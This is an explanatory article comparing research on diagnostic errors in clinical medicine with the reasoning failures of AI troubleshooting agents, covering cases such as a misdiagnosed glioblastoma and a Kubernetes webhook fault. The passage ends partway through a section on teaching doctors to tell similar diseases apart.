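# Checking AI troubleshooting hypotheses against diagnostic error research in clinical medicine

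## How a cause is diagnosed in a patient and in a computer system

Diagnosis is reasoning backwards from symptoms to their cause. A doctor does it for a patient with a fever, and an engineer does it for a website that has started returning errors. In computing, AI agents now do some of this work. These are programs built around a language model that query a failing system, propose a cause and sometimes carry out the repair. People or other software then act on the proposed cause, or causal hypothesis. Medical researchers have studied for decades how plausible hypotheses turn out to be wrong, and most of the vocabulary for such mistakes comes from medicine.

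### The diagnostic cycle

In the standard account of diagnosis, doctors work in a loop. *The Diagnostic Process* (2015), by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, describes the steps. The clinician gathers information by interviewing and examining the patient, ordering tests and consulting colleagues, then interprets the results and forms a working diagnosis. This may be a single condition, but more often it is a differential diagnosis, an explicit list of competing causes that could explain the findings. The clinician shortens the list as new results come in. Once only one or two candidates remain, the clinician verifies the leading diagnosis by checking whether it accounts for the signs and symptoms, whether it fits the patient's physiology and risk factors, and whether one diagnosis is enough. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the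 loop starts again.

Clinicians usually have to act before they are certain of the diagnosis. The committee therefore aims for information gathering to reduce uncertainty only enough to choose the next step well. Treatment can begin while the diagnosis is still provisional, and the patient's response at follow-up gives clinicians new evidence for reassessing it.

Engineers describe nearly the same procedure. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* is a guide for site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep production computer systems running and respond to their failures; "production" means the live systems that users depend on. The engineer starts from a problem report, looks at what the system has recorded about itself, lists possible causes and tests them. A test can be passive, comparing a hypothesis with the records, or active, changing the system in a controlled way and watching what happens.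 Google calls the active kind "treating" the system. In a major outage it tells engineers to resist looking for the cause at all until they have restored service, for example by diverting traffic to healthy machines, while saving the logs for later. Root cause analysis (RCA), the search for the fault that started the failure, can wait. (In hospitals the same phrase also means a formal review after a patient has come to harm.)

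In one of Google's own cases, a sensible hypothesis failed. A customer's application had become almost ten times slower, and a developer noticed that the slowdown coincided with a rise in one kind of database call, which often points to a missing index. An index would have been easy to add, but the engineers then saw that images, which never came from that database, had slowed down too. On Google's advice, the customer moved to more powerful machines and got through a product launch before anyone knew what was wrong. It later turned out that a security scanner had triggered an old bug and created thousands of access-control records, and the application was checking all of them on every request.

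The images settled the matter because the competing explanations predicted different things about them. In general, an observation shifts the odds between two causes by the ratio of the probabilities that each cause gives it:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | cause A) / P(observation | cause B)

If both causes predict the observation equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were, however striking the observation looks.

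### What counts as a diagnostic error, and how often it happens

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) defines diagnostic error as the failure to "establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem(s)" or to "communicate that explanation to the patient". Errors therefore include diagnoses that are wrong, missed or late, as well as correct diagnoses that nobody tells the patient. The committee set no deadline, because "timely" may mean minutes for one condition and weeks for another. An incomplete working diagnosis is not necessarily an error, and neither is a mistake that someone catches in time. If a radiologist reports nothing significant on a chest X-ray and the patient's own doctor spots the problem on the same image, the committee calls it a near miss.

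Other researchers define diagnostic error by the process instead of the outcome. They require a missed opportunity, meaning a point at which the clinicians could have acted differently and reached the right answer sooner. If a disease's symptoms would mislead every careful doctor, the patient goes without an accurate explanation but nobody has missed an opportunity, so the case is an error only under the committee's definition. Applied to computing, the committee's definition would cover an agent that names the wrong component, one that names the right component after hours of avoidable outage, and one whose correct finding never reaches the engineer on call.

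For *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 347 adults admitted in 2022 to the internal medicine wards of five Swiss hospitals. They found at least one diagnostic error in 52 patients (15%, 95% confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%). They used the missed-opportunity definition, so the figure excludes errors that nobody could have avoided.

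The interval reflects only chance in which patients were sampled, and the reviewers' judgement adds further uncertainty. Two internists read the records independently and agreed on an error in 18 patients. They disagreed on 48 others, and judged 32 of these to be errors after discussion with senior colleagues. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.43. A second statistic, better suited to rare findings, was 0.84, mostly because the reviewers agreed about the many patients with no error. Marx and colleagues cite earlier studies with rates from 5% to 23% of inpatients, so 15% is best read as an estimate for general medical wards in one hospital network.

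National totals are even less reliable. A US government agency's report suggested that more than 7.4 million emergency patients may be misdiagnosed. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* notes that this figure is extrapolated from four small studies, all from outside the United States.

### A brain tumour treated as vasculitis

Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, comments on a case that illustrates the main terms. A healthy man of 44 came to hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain. A biopsy found evidence of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, and his doctors made that their provisional diagnosis after consulting three specialties. They gave him steroids and a drug that suppresses the immune system. He improved and went home. He still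 felt well over the next month, while repeated MRI scans showed the masses growing. Four months after his first visit he came back disoriented and struggling to speak and to understand speech. A second biopsy showed glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

Newman-Toker, a neurologist, doesn't fault the first diagnosis. Vasculitis explained all the recent symptoms, and since it carries a risk of stroke, early treatment made sense. But the doctors later stopped treating the diagnosis as provisional, both in the notes and in their own thinking, and nobody reconsidered it. This is **premature closure**, which means accepting a diagnosis before testing it adequately against the alternatives. Newman-Toker also sees **anchoring**, which means giving an early finding or hypothesis too much weight and adjusting too little to later evidence. The two overlap, but premature closure means stopping the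 search, whereas anchored doctors may keep ordering tests, as these did, and give the results too little weight.

**Confirmation bias** is seeking or favouring evidence that supports the current hypothesis. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Cognitive Errors Taxonomy* (2023), a short list from a Massachusetts patient-safety body, contrasts it with looking for evidence that would refute the hypothesis. The closest thing to it in this case is the weight the doctors gave to the man's improvement. Steroids relieve symptoms in many conditions, including tumours with swelling around them, so improvement was to be expected under either diagnosis, and the ratio in the formula above would have been close to 1. Newman-Toker advises treating a response to treatment like any other diagnostic test, with its own rates of false positives and false negatives, and observes that doctors rarely do this.

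**Satisfaction of search**, often called "search satisficing" in medical lists, means stopping after finding one abnormality although others remain. For example, a radiologist may find one fracture and overlook a second on the same film. The vasculitis case is not an example of this error.

**Calibration** is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. When a well-calibrated doctor rates diagnoses at 80%, about eight in ten turn out to be correct. In the vasculitis case, the pathologist had doubts that were never properly communicated to the treating team. Newman-Toker proposes writing a grade of certainty beside every diagnosis, such as "likely" for 51–75% and "definite" for 91–99%, and letting doctors compare their grades with what they later learn. His proposal is not based on a trial.

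**Automation bias** is following a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence gives good reason to reject it. For example, an engineer might approve an agent's repair even though a graph on the next screen shows evidence against it.

All these labels are easy to apply once the second biopsy result is known, and Newman-Toker himself warns that hindsight distorts such reviews. Researchers also disagree about whether these biases cause most errors or merely describe them.

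### What an AI troubleshooting agent does

An agent of this kind works through the engineer's loop by issuing commands. Its evidence is telemetry, the data a running system records about itself. Metrics are measurements taken over time, such as memory use or requests per second. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they run, and a trace records the path of one request through the components that handle it.

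*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment that runs realistic applications, injects a fault, and hands the failing system to an agent. The agent can query metrics, logs and traces, and it can inspect or change the system with kubectl, a command-line tool. It submits a diagnosis in plain language, then attempts a repair. The researchers can add noise, meaning brief, unrelated disturbances that clear up by themselves, to make the setting more realistic. The agents they tested issued on average about 19 to 28 read-only kubectl commands before changing anything, and most of these listed the current state of components or fetched their logs.

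What an agent looks at depends heavily on its harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, checks and permissions. Clark and colleagues ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in two harnesses. Stratus, designed for site reliability engineering (SRE), filters the telemetry before the model receives it and provides ready-made tools for metrics, traces and maps of how services depend on each other. Agents running in Stratus used those tools for 15–17% of their calls. The share was 2–3% in Claude Code, a general coding agent that has to locate the telemetry services and write raw requests to them. Stratus can also undo a failed repair and try another.

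Permissions matter as much as tools, because a wrong action on a live system can disrupt a service immediately. For this reason, Google's *AI in SRE* describes one system that reasons about the incident (AI Operator) and a separate one that executes the changes (Actus). A harness also may or may not provide memory. According to *The Long Game* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), today's agents start every session from scratch, so if the same failure recurs, a new agent has to find the cause again.

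An investigation's trajectory is the full record of the agent's reasoning, queries and results, in order. Trajectories make some errors easy to locate. In one SREGym problem, the researchers had removed a setting that an online shop's customer-facing frontend needed to send certain requests. Clark and colleagues report that the agent did not inspect the frontend in any run with Stratus or Claude Code. Under Stratus it attributed the failure to a different component with a low memory limit, and under Claude Code to the tracing system. The behavior looks like premature closure, but the trajectory can't show whether anything inside the model resembles what happens in a doctor's mind.

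A successful repair can mislead much as the steroids did. After submitting a wrong diagnosis, agents in SREGym still fixed the failure in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and on whether there was noise. Some matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy, and others tried again after the first attempt failed.

### The pod that keeps running out of memory

*Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault from SREGym that is simple enough to follow from start to finish. It involves Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines. Kubernetes runs these programs in pods. A pod holds one or more containers, each a packaged program that can have its own memory limit. Engineers usually write a template from which Kubernetes creates the pods, rather than creating them by hand.

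In this case, the pods of nginx-thrift, a program in a small social network built for testing, kept running out of memory. According to Google Cloud's documentation, when a container reaches its memory limit and the operating system can't free enough memory inside it, the operating system kills a process there. If that was the container's main process, Kubernetes marks the container "OOMKilled", for "out of memory". The template for nginx-thrift allowed 256Mi (mebibytes, slightly more than megabytes), but the live pods had 16Mi.

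A mutating admission webhook was cutting the memory limit of every new nginx-thrift pod, while the template stayed correct. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* explains that this type of component receives each request to create or alter an object and can modify the object before the system accepts it. Organisations use such webhooks to enforce defaults, such as a security setting that every pod must carry.

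An investigator who sees only the repeated kills has several more familiar explanations to choose from.

| Tempting hypothesis | What it predicts | Observation that separates it from the true cause |
|---|---|---|
| Memory leak (the program never releases memory it has used) | Memory use climbs over the pod's life towards the 256Mi in the template | The kills come at 16Mi, and a brand-new pod already has that limit before any leak could build up |
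| Traffic surge | Requests rise before the kills | New pods have a limit of 16Mi instead of the template's 256Mi, which extra requests could not cause |
| Wrong limit in the template | Template and live pod show the same low figure | The template has 256Mi and the live pod 16Mi |

The OOMKilled status fits every cause in the table equally well, so it can't distinguish between them by itself. Comparing a live pod's memory limit with the limit in its template is more useful, because leaks and surges increase memory use but can't change the limit. A leak or surge could still be present as a second fault, which an engineer would discover only by restoring the limit and watching memory use afterwards.

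The obvious fixes don't work here. Restarting the program helps only until it is killed again, though this can look like a recovery for a while. If the pod is deleted, Kubernetes creates another, and the webhook cuts its memory limit to 16Mi again. Raising the limit in the template also fails if the webhook overwrites whatever value it finds there.

The mismatch does not show which webhook changed the limit, because the cluster had four other webhook configurations. Su and colleagues' diagnostic program checked which webhook's rules matched the pod and correctly inferred that that webhook had changed the limit. A direct test would be to switch the webhook off, create a single pod and read its limit. A limit of 256Mi would confirm the cause. This test is risky on a live system because other pods may depend on rules that the same webhook enforces.

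In Su and colleagues' program, which contained no language-model agent, ordinary code collected the evidence and put the 16Mi and 256Mi figures side by side. Jev, a model that picks from a list of supplied options, then chose the most likely source. The researchers credit the code that collected the evidence with much of the diagnostic work. An agent that must decide for itself to compare the pod with the template has a harder task.

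Webhooks also cause this sort of trouble outside test environments. Slides from a 2022 USENIX conference for SREs describe an incident in a live cluster of about 1,000 machines and 23,000 pods. Pods belonging to many owners restarted with no obvious connection between them, and the engineers traced a change in the pods' specifications to a mutating webhook.

### How far the two settings resemble each other

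The greatest advantage of computer systems is that researchers can know the right answer in advance. In SREGym, they injected the fault, so they can compare an agent's diagnosis with it. Marx and colleagues had only the patients' records, which two trained reviewers often read differently. Engineers can also replay an incident. The monitoring company Datadog says it tests its agent on archived telemetry from real incidents whose causes its own staff have labelled, though those labels are human diagnoses and could be wrong. Engineers can often roll back a change that made things worse, whereas a doctor can't return a patient to their earlier condition and try a different drug.

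Live systems, however, are harder to diagnose than test environments. Google notes that engineers often can't reproduce a production failure, either because it requires an unusual system state or because nobody will accept more downtime. Active tests can also disturb what they measure. For example, turning on detailed logging may further slow a system that was already slow. Clark and colleagues stress that an agent working from a replayed recording can't probe the system and watch how it responds, so replay leaves out much of the skill that a live investigation requires.

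Missing evidence makes diagnosis harder in both fields. Some SREGym failures occur only when two conditions are present, and one of them, a cap on processing power or memory, produces no error message, so an agent can find it only by inspecting the configuration. In medicine, *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* describes emergency doctors making decisions under time pressure, with incomplete information and several patients at once.

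A patient or a computer system can also have several faults at once. Half of the patients in Marx and colleagues' sample had three or more active conditions, and errors were more than twice as common among them (21% against 9%), although that comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the groups. One SREGym problem combines a wrong network port, which makes users' requests fail, with a scheduling mistake that stops only a monitoring tool. If an agent repairs only the monitoring tool, it has fixed a real fault, but users' requests still fail. Google's guide cites Hickam's dictum, a medical maxim that several common problems may explain the symptoms better than one rare one.

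Doctors and engineers can also be under pressure to act before they know the cause. The doctors who suspected vasculitis had reason to treat before they were sure, because waiting risked a stroke. Google's engineers had not found the fault in a customer's application, but they recommended larger machines because the customer had a launch the following week.

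## The view that reasoning shortcuts cause diagnostic errors

Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, and Mark Graber, an American internist, are the best-known advocates of the view that many diagnostic errors are made by doctors who knew enough to get the answer right. With practice, clinicians learn to recognise patterns and can go straight to a likely diagnosis without working through every possibility. These mental shortcuts, or heuristics, are quick and usually right. According to *Avoiding Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* (2020), a cognitive bias arises when a heuristic fails, and researchers have named more than 100 biases and heuristics.

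The vasculitis case shows why the view is persuasive. The man's doctors stopped asking what the masses on his scans were, and a lecture on glioblastoma would not have corrected that mistake. Ely, Graber and Croskerry, in *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, think this happens often, and trace many errors to "cognitive biases and failed heuristics". Croskerry calls these biases "cognitive dispositions to respond". One list of them, *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond*, includes a warning that confirmation bias can make anchoring much worse.

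If this view is right, doctors should sometimes miss diseases they know well. Their answers should also depend on the order in which they receive the facts.

### A review of one hundred errors

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) collected 100 errors involving internists from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors injured the patient, and 33 patients died. The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed everything that contributed to each error. They classed these factors as no-fault, such as a disease presenting in an unusual way; system-related, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures; or cognitive, meaning failures in the doctor's own knowledge, data gathering or reasoning.

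Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the cases and system-related factors to 65%. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports that 28% of cases had only cognitive factors, 19% only system-related factors and 7% only no-fault factors, which leaves 46% with both cognitive and system-related causes. A typical case had about six contributing factors. Most of the cognitive problems were what Graber and colleagues call faulty synthesis, in which the doctor had the information but put it together badly. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

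This is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The cases came from reports and autopsies, so they aren't a random sample of errors. The reviewers also knew that every diagnosis was wrong, and a doctor who settled on a wrong answer will nearly always look as though they stopped too soon. Doctors who are right may stop just as early, so without a comparison group of correct diagnoses, the 100 cases can't show whether stopping early makes an error more likely. Reviewers may also disagree on the labels. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) cites an experiment in which experts in diagnostic error frequently disagreed about which biases a case contained.

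Newer hospital records leave the same doubt. In the Swiss study, Marx and colleagues judged that doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis in 40 of the 52 patients with errors, and had failed to order appropriate tests in 31. The record rarely shows whether a doctor didn't think of a disease because they had already settled on another one, or because they had never learned that it can look the way it did in that patient.

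### What the triage note mentions

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for anchoring in ordinary practice. They analysed 108,019 visits to the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had heart failure and were short of breath. Heart failure causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Before the doctor sees the patient, a triage nurse enters a short reason for the visit. The nurse mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits and recorded only the complaint, such as "shortness of breath", in the rest.

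When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors tested for an embolism in 8.8% of visits, compared with 13.4% when it didn't, and ordered blood tests for worsening heart failure in 78.0%, compared with 71.1%. When they did test for an embolism, they took 15.5 minutes longer if the note mentioned heart failure. These figures adjust for recorded differences between patients and compare visits to the same doctor, so they don't simply reflect some doctors ordering more tests than others.

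Nurses may have written "heart failure" for patients whose breathlessness really did come from the heart. If so, fewer of those patients should have turned out to have a clot. Doctors diagnosed clots in fewer of them in the emergency department (0.08%, against 0.23% of other patients), but within 30 days the rates were almost the same, at 1.2% and 1.1%. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher, so their risk could still have been about a fifth lower, which is a smaller drop than the one-third cut in testing.

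Only about 4,400 visits had a note mentioning heart failure, and the unadjusted rate of 0.05% for clots found in the emergency department comes to roughly two patients. The 30-day count may also include clots that formed after the visit, which would make the groups look more alike than they were on the day of the visit. Ly and colleagues suggest that a patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" probably tells the doctor the same thing, so the doctor may be responding to the patient and not to the note. Their data also lacked some signs that doctors use, such as swelling in both legs. They expect anchoring to account for only a small part of delayed embolism diagnoses, and they don't know whether the delays hurt anyone.

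Two other doctors, Aberegg and Graham, objected that earlier research on anchoring had used numbers as anchors, not diagnoses. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) accepted this and agreed that controlled experiments would be useful. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues used numerical anchors in *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*. They gave 124 people, from medical students to practising physicians, scenarios that included a value from an earlier assessment, and the participants' estimates shifted towards it. Level of training made no significant difference. This fits the idea that experience doesn't protect against shortcuts, although a sample of this size could easily miss a modest benefit.

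### An experiment with misleading details

In a controlled experiment reported in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates to diagnose 12 written cases based on real patients. The researchers could add a "salient distracting finding" to each case, a detail that strongly suggests a wrong disease. One case described a 45-year-old lawyer with cirrhosis, who had abdominal pain, a history of heavy drinking and an irregular liver. The distracting finding was that he had had surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier. If a student answered "recurrent prostate cancer", the researchers counted it as an error linked to that finding.

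Each student saw 12 different cases, four with a misleading detail at the beginning, four with it at the end and four without it. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the researchers recorded the time spent on each to distinguish between two explanations of how a misleading detail causes errors. If students accept the wrong diagnosis and stop considering others, they should get through the rest of the case faster, but if the detail makes them weigh two diagnoses against each other, they should slow down.

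| Position of the misleading detail | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Errors linked to the detail | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.27 | 13% | 0.49 s |
| At the end | 0.17 | 30% | 0.46 s |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 33% | 0.44 s |

Accuracy fell wherever the misleading detail appeared, and the difference between early and late placement was not statistically significant. Only the early detail reliably reduced reading time, by about 11%. Students read both the history and the physical examination faster. The examination screen came after the misleading detail, so the faster reading continued beyond the passage that contained it.

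Al Essa and colleagues describe this as the first direct measurement of premature closure, but concede that shorter reading doesn't prove premature closure. A student who already believes that the cancer has returned may skim the remaining screens for support, which would be confirmation bias. The instructions may also have encouraged haste. Students were told to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, and they were told that "the first impression is often correct".

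The late detail makes the interpretation even harder, because it produced nearly as many of the predicted errors without reliably shortening reading time. Students had little left to skim by then, so they may still have settled on a diagnosis too early in some other sense. But faster reading can't be the only way a misleading detail leads to a wrong answer.

The students are also an odd group for testing a theory about people who know enough to make the right diagnosis, because they scored only 0.27 even without a misleading detail. Al Essa and colleagues themselves suspect that lack of knowledge makes people vulnerable to bias, and cite earlier experiments in which physicians who knew the features that separate similar diseases were not misled. Geoffrey Norman, a prominent critic of the shortcut view, makes a related argument. The experiment is still good evidence that one striking detail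 can lead people towards a particular wrong diagnosis, and that they read less carefully, or at least faster, when that detail comes first.

### Telling anchoring from confirmation bias

Anchoring and confirmation bias can lead a doctor to the same wrong diagnosis, so the diagnosis alone doesn't show which bias was involved. Martínez and Martínez point out that an anchor doesn't need to be meaningful. In classic experiments, even random numbers shifted people's estimates. But confirmation bias needs a hypothesis to confirm. They suggest giving some doctors a neutral cue, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and others a meaningful one, such as a patient's own suggestion of a disease. Half of each group would write down their hypotheses before the cue and half afterwards, and a control group would get no cue. If the neutral cue shifted the doctors' judgements, that would be evidence of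 anchoring.

Researchers can also record which tests doctors order. Doctors show confirmation bias when they mainly order tests that could support their current hypothesis and neglect tests that could support the alternatives.

By this standard, neither the triage study nor the student experiment isolates anchoring. "Heart failure" and "prostate cancer" are both meaningful cues, and nobody recorded what the doctors or students suspected beforehand. In the triage study, doctors ordered more tests for heart failure and fewer for embolism, which is some of the imbalance that Martínez and Martínez associate with confirmation bias. That isn't decisive, because a normal result on the heart failure test would have counted against heart failure. Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms at triage and leaving out the suggested diagnosis. A hospital can use this advice whether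 the bias is anchoring or confirmation bias.

### The same errors in AI agents

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) looked for similar errors in the trajectories of AI models. They simulated 48,000 failures using 300 fault cases from two test applications and six open-source models, all much weaker than the best models of 2026. Each model received a set of alerts and had to rank the three most likely causes. In some runs, the model received a full map of the system and had to answer immediately. In others, it could query the map in steps. At best, the three answers included the right component and fault type in 36% of cases on the easier application and 9% on the harder one.

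The researchers read 170 outputs to build a list of 16 reasoning failures. These include inventing evidence, putting events in the wrong order, and blaming the component that reported a problem instead of the one that caused it. GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 trajectories. Its rule was to mark anchoring if the model being assessed had an opportunity to explore but offered fewer than two reasonable alternatives and went straight to a definitive cause.

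In medical terms, this is closer to premature closure than to anchoring. A separate category, "failure to update belief", better matches the medical meaning of anchoring. For example, a model might name the Redis cache as the cause, receive a tool result showing that Redis is normal, and still name Redis in its final answer.

Riddell and colleagues measured how well each failure predicted a wrong answer by comparing two probabilities:

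relative risk = P(correct | failure present) / P(correct | failure absent)

Models that anchored were less than 0.55 times as likely to be right as models that didn't, and the difference was more than 15 percentage points. For example, if models that didn't anchor were right 40% of the time, a ratio of 0.55 would mean that models that did were right 22% of the time. Failure to update, getting stuck in repetition, and choosing evidence arbitrarily also met both thresholds.

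This association doesn't show that anchoring halves an agent's accuracy, because a difficult fault could cause both poor exploration and a wrong answer. Part of the association also comes from the scoring. A run counted as correct if any of its three answers was right, so a model with fewer real alternatives had fewer chances. Hindsight may matter here too, as it did in the review of 100 medical errors. GPT-5 apparently had the answer while grading, since its instructions describe the true cause as "context only" and forbid marking a failure merely because the model got it wrong. However, two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the labelled trajectories, with very high agreement (a kappa of 0.92).

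One part of the study was an experiment in which the researchers withheld different kinds of telemetry. Removing the trace alerts often improved the diagnoses, by up to 7 percentage points. They noticed that models given these alerts tended to focus on which services called each other and neglect other connections, such as which machine a service ran on. The medical students also did better without a distracting detail. But the traces were noisy and took up a lot of space, so the models may have been overloaded more than misled.

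Experiments on medical cases show more clearly whether models know enough but investigate badly. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) either gave a model all the information about a patient at once or made it ask for the history, examination findings and tests itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first choice was correct in 69% of cases with full information and 35% when it had to ask. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 61% to 23%, and on average made only two requests for history or examination findings and one or two for tests. The models could evidently recognise many of the diseases they missed when they had to ask, as the shortcut view would predict. But knowing what to ask is also a kind of medical knowledge, and a model that asks the wrong questions has a problem with missing evidence as well as with reasoning.

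### Answering when no answer is right

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, studied whether models commit to an answer when they shouldn't. They took multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing material (MedQA) and African medical schools (AfriMed-QA), and removed the correct option from half of them. The five models could choose an option or abstain. On the altered questions, the models still chose an option about 70% of the time on average, though they did well on the unaltered ones.

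The researchers also used 861 health conversations and 191 queries that physicians had written to provoke unsafe advice. Another model judged whether each response should have asked for more information, expressed doubt, referred the patient or refused. The table shows how often each model committed to an answer when it shouldn't have, before the researchers added a safety instruction. The instruction lowered these rates but did not eliminate the problem.

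| Model | MedQA, correct option removed | AfriMed-QA, correct option removed | Health conversations | Adversarial queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 68% | 21% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 82% | 25% | 59% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 73% | 24% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 53% | 34% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 74% | 45% | 91% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst of the five models on the multiple-choice questions and the best on the adversarial queries. If premature closure were a single trait that models have to different degrees, the ranking should be more stable. Failure rates also varied greatly with the setting. When a conversation lacked important information but contained no obvious danger signs, models answered without asking for that information 73% to 96% of the time. When the situation was potentially urgent, they were not cautious enough in 5% to 36% of cases.

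Handler and colleagues did not give the altered questions to doctors, so the study can't show whether models handle them worse than people do. A doctor sitting an exam might also pick the least bad option, since exam questions normally have a correct answer.

### Whether a shared label means a shared mechanism

Chiu and colleagues write that the models' failures "mirror common issues in clinical practice", including fixation on a first hypothesis and premature closure. Borrowing these medical terms is reasonable on practical grounds, because they describe behaviour that engineers can look for in a trajectory and they suggest experiments. For example, an engineer who sees that an agent never inspected the failing frontend can send it back to look without knowing why it stopped.

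Researchers have used the same words for different behaviours. Al Essa and colleagues measured premature closure as faster reading, Riddell and colleagues judge anchoring by counting alternatives, and Handler and colleagues look for cases where the model answered when it should have held back. An agent can fail one of these tests and pass another. Handler and colleagues' example of premature closure is Grok 3's response to a patient with unexplained hand tremors, which gave a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice. The model may well have needed to ask more questions first, but a doctor who is still considering several causes has not settled on a diagnosis.

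Explanations of the human errors don't transfer easily to models either. *Avoiding Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* attributes some of them to ego, the wish to be right and the tendency to become attached to a first impression. A model could develop the habit of picking an option in a multiple-choice test without any such motives, through training on exam questions that always have an answer. Reading time also has no direct equivalent, since a language model processes all the text in its prompt.

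Agents may also stop investigating for technical reasons. Qwen 3 4B, a small model in Riddell and colleagues' study, used the tools for exploring the system map in only 23% of its runs in one of the step-by-step set-ups. In the other set-up, which required it to plan first, 87% of its runs hit execution errors, such as reaching the step limit. An agent that stopped because of such an error can look the same, from its final answer alone, as one that was confident in its diagnosis.

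Repeating the student experiment with agents would provide better evidence. Researchers could inject the webhook fault from the memory example and put a log message suggesting a memory leak in the agent's first query result, put it in the last, or leave it out. They could then count how many queries the agent makes afterwards and check whether it ever compares the live pod with its template. Riddell and colleagues ran a loosely related test in which they arranged the same alerts by time or by component, and this rarely made a significant difference. But they didn't plant any of the alerts to mislead, so we can infer little about anchoring from the result. Unlike students, agents can face all three versions of the same case without remembering the others, because researchers can start a fresh agent each time.

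## The view that missing knowledge and evidence cause diagnostic errors

Geoffrey Norman, Sandra Monteiro, Henk Schmidt and other researchers in medical education disagree with the shortcut view. They think doctors make diagnostic errors mainly when they don't know the discriminating features of a disease, which are the findings that separate it from others that look like it. For example, coeliac disease and inflammatory bowel disease can both cause long-lasting diarrhoea. A doctor may know both diseases from lectures and still not know which findings point to one rather than the other.

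A doctor who has heard of a disease may still not know enough to recognise the form it takes in a particular patient. This is a reply to supporters of the shortcut view, who can point out that most doctors who miss a disease have heard of it. Missing knowledge can also explain the vasculitis case, if the doctors weren't firmly aware that steroids also relieve swelling around tumours.

If missing knowledge is the main problem, teaching doctors which features distinguish certain diseases should protect them against misleading clues, but only when diagnosing those diseases. The doctors who resist such clues would also not necessarily be the ones who think longest.

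### Judging the reasoning after the outcome is known

Much of the evidence for the shortcut view comes from reviews of known errors, so it depends on reviewers' ability to recognise biases. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) tested this ability in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, a web survey of 37 physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, who probably knew more about diagnostic error than most doctors. Each physician read eight ambiguous cases, including how a doctor had investigated the patient, and chose from a list the biases they thought were present. Half of the cases had endings that implied the doctor was right, and the rest implied the doctor was wrong.

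The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the doctor appeared to be right and 3.45 when the doctor appeared to be wrong, although the reasoning was the same. They hardly agreed on which biases were present, with agreement on individual biases ranging from 0.000 to 0.044 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

The low agreement is partly a result of the design, because the researchers chose cases with two about equally likely diagnoses and no obvious bias. Reviewers might agree more about a case like the vasculitis one. The effect of the ending is harder to dismiss. *Using case vignettes*, a later survey about acute care, also reports that knowing the outcome affects how clinicians judge a case. These findings make a count of biases in known errors very hard to interpret, though they don't show that doctors are free of bias.

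Reviewers may also overlook missing knowledge. Graber and colleagues attributed only about 3% of the 100 errors they studied to it. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* reports a far larger share among students, partly as expected, since they are beginners. But its researchers also had more detailed information about the students' reasoning. They suspect that Graber's team attributed some errors caused by knowledge gaps to premature closure or failed heuristics because the available information didn't reveal the gaps.

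*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) discusses an example from Graber's review in which doctors wrongly diagnosed sepsis in a patient with a high but stable white blood cell count and myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder. The reviewers classed this as giving a finding too much weight, but the doctors may have known the syndrome without knowing that it could look like this.

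### Teaching doctors to tell similar diseases apart

The best evidence for the knowledge view is an experiment that changed what doctors knew. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) ran it with 91 residents (doctors in specialist training) at eight Brazilian hospitals and reported it in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*. Availability bias is the tendency to favour a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind, for instance because the doctor has just seen another patient with it.

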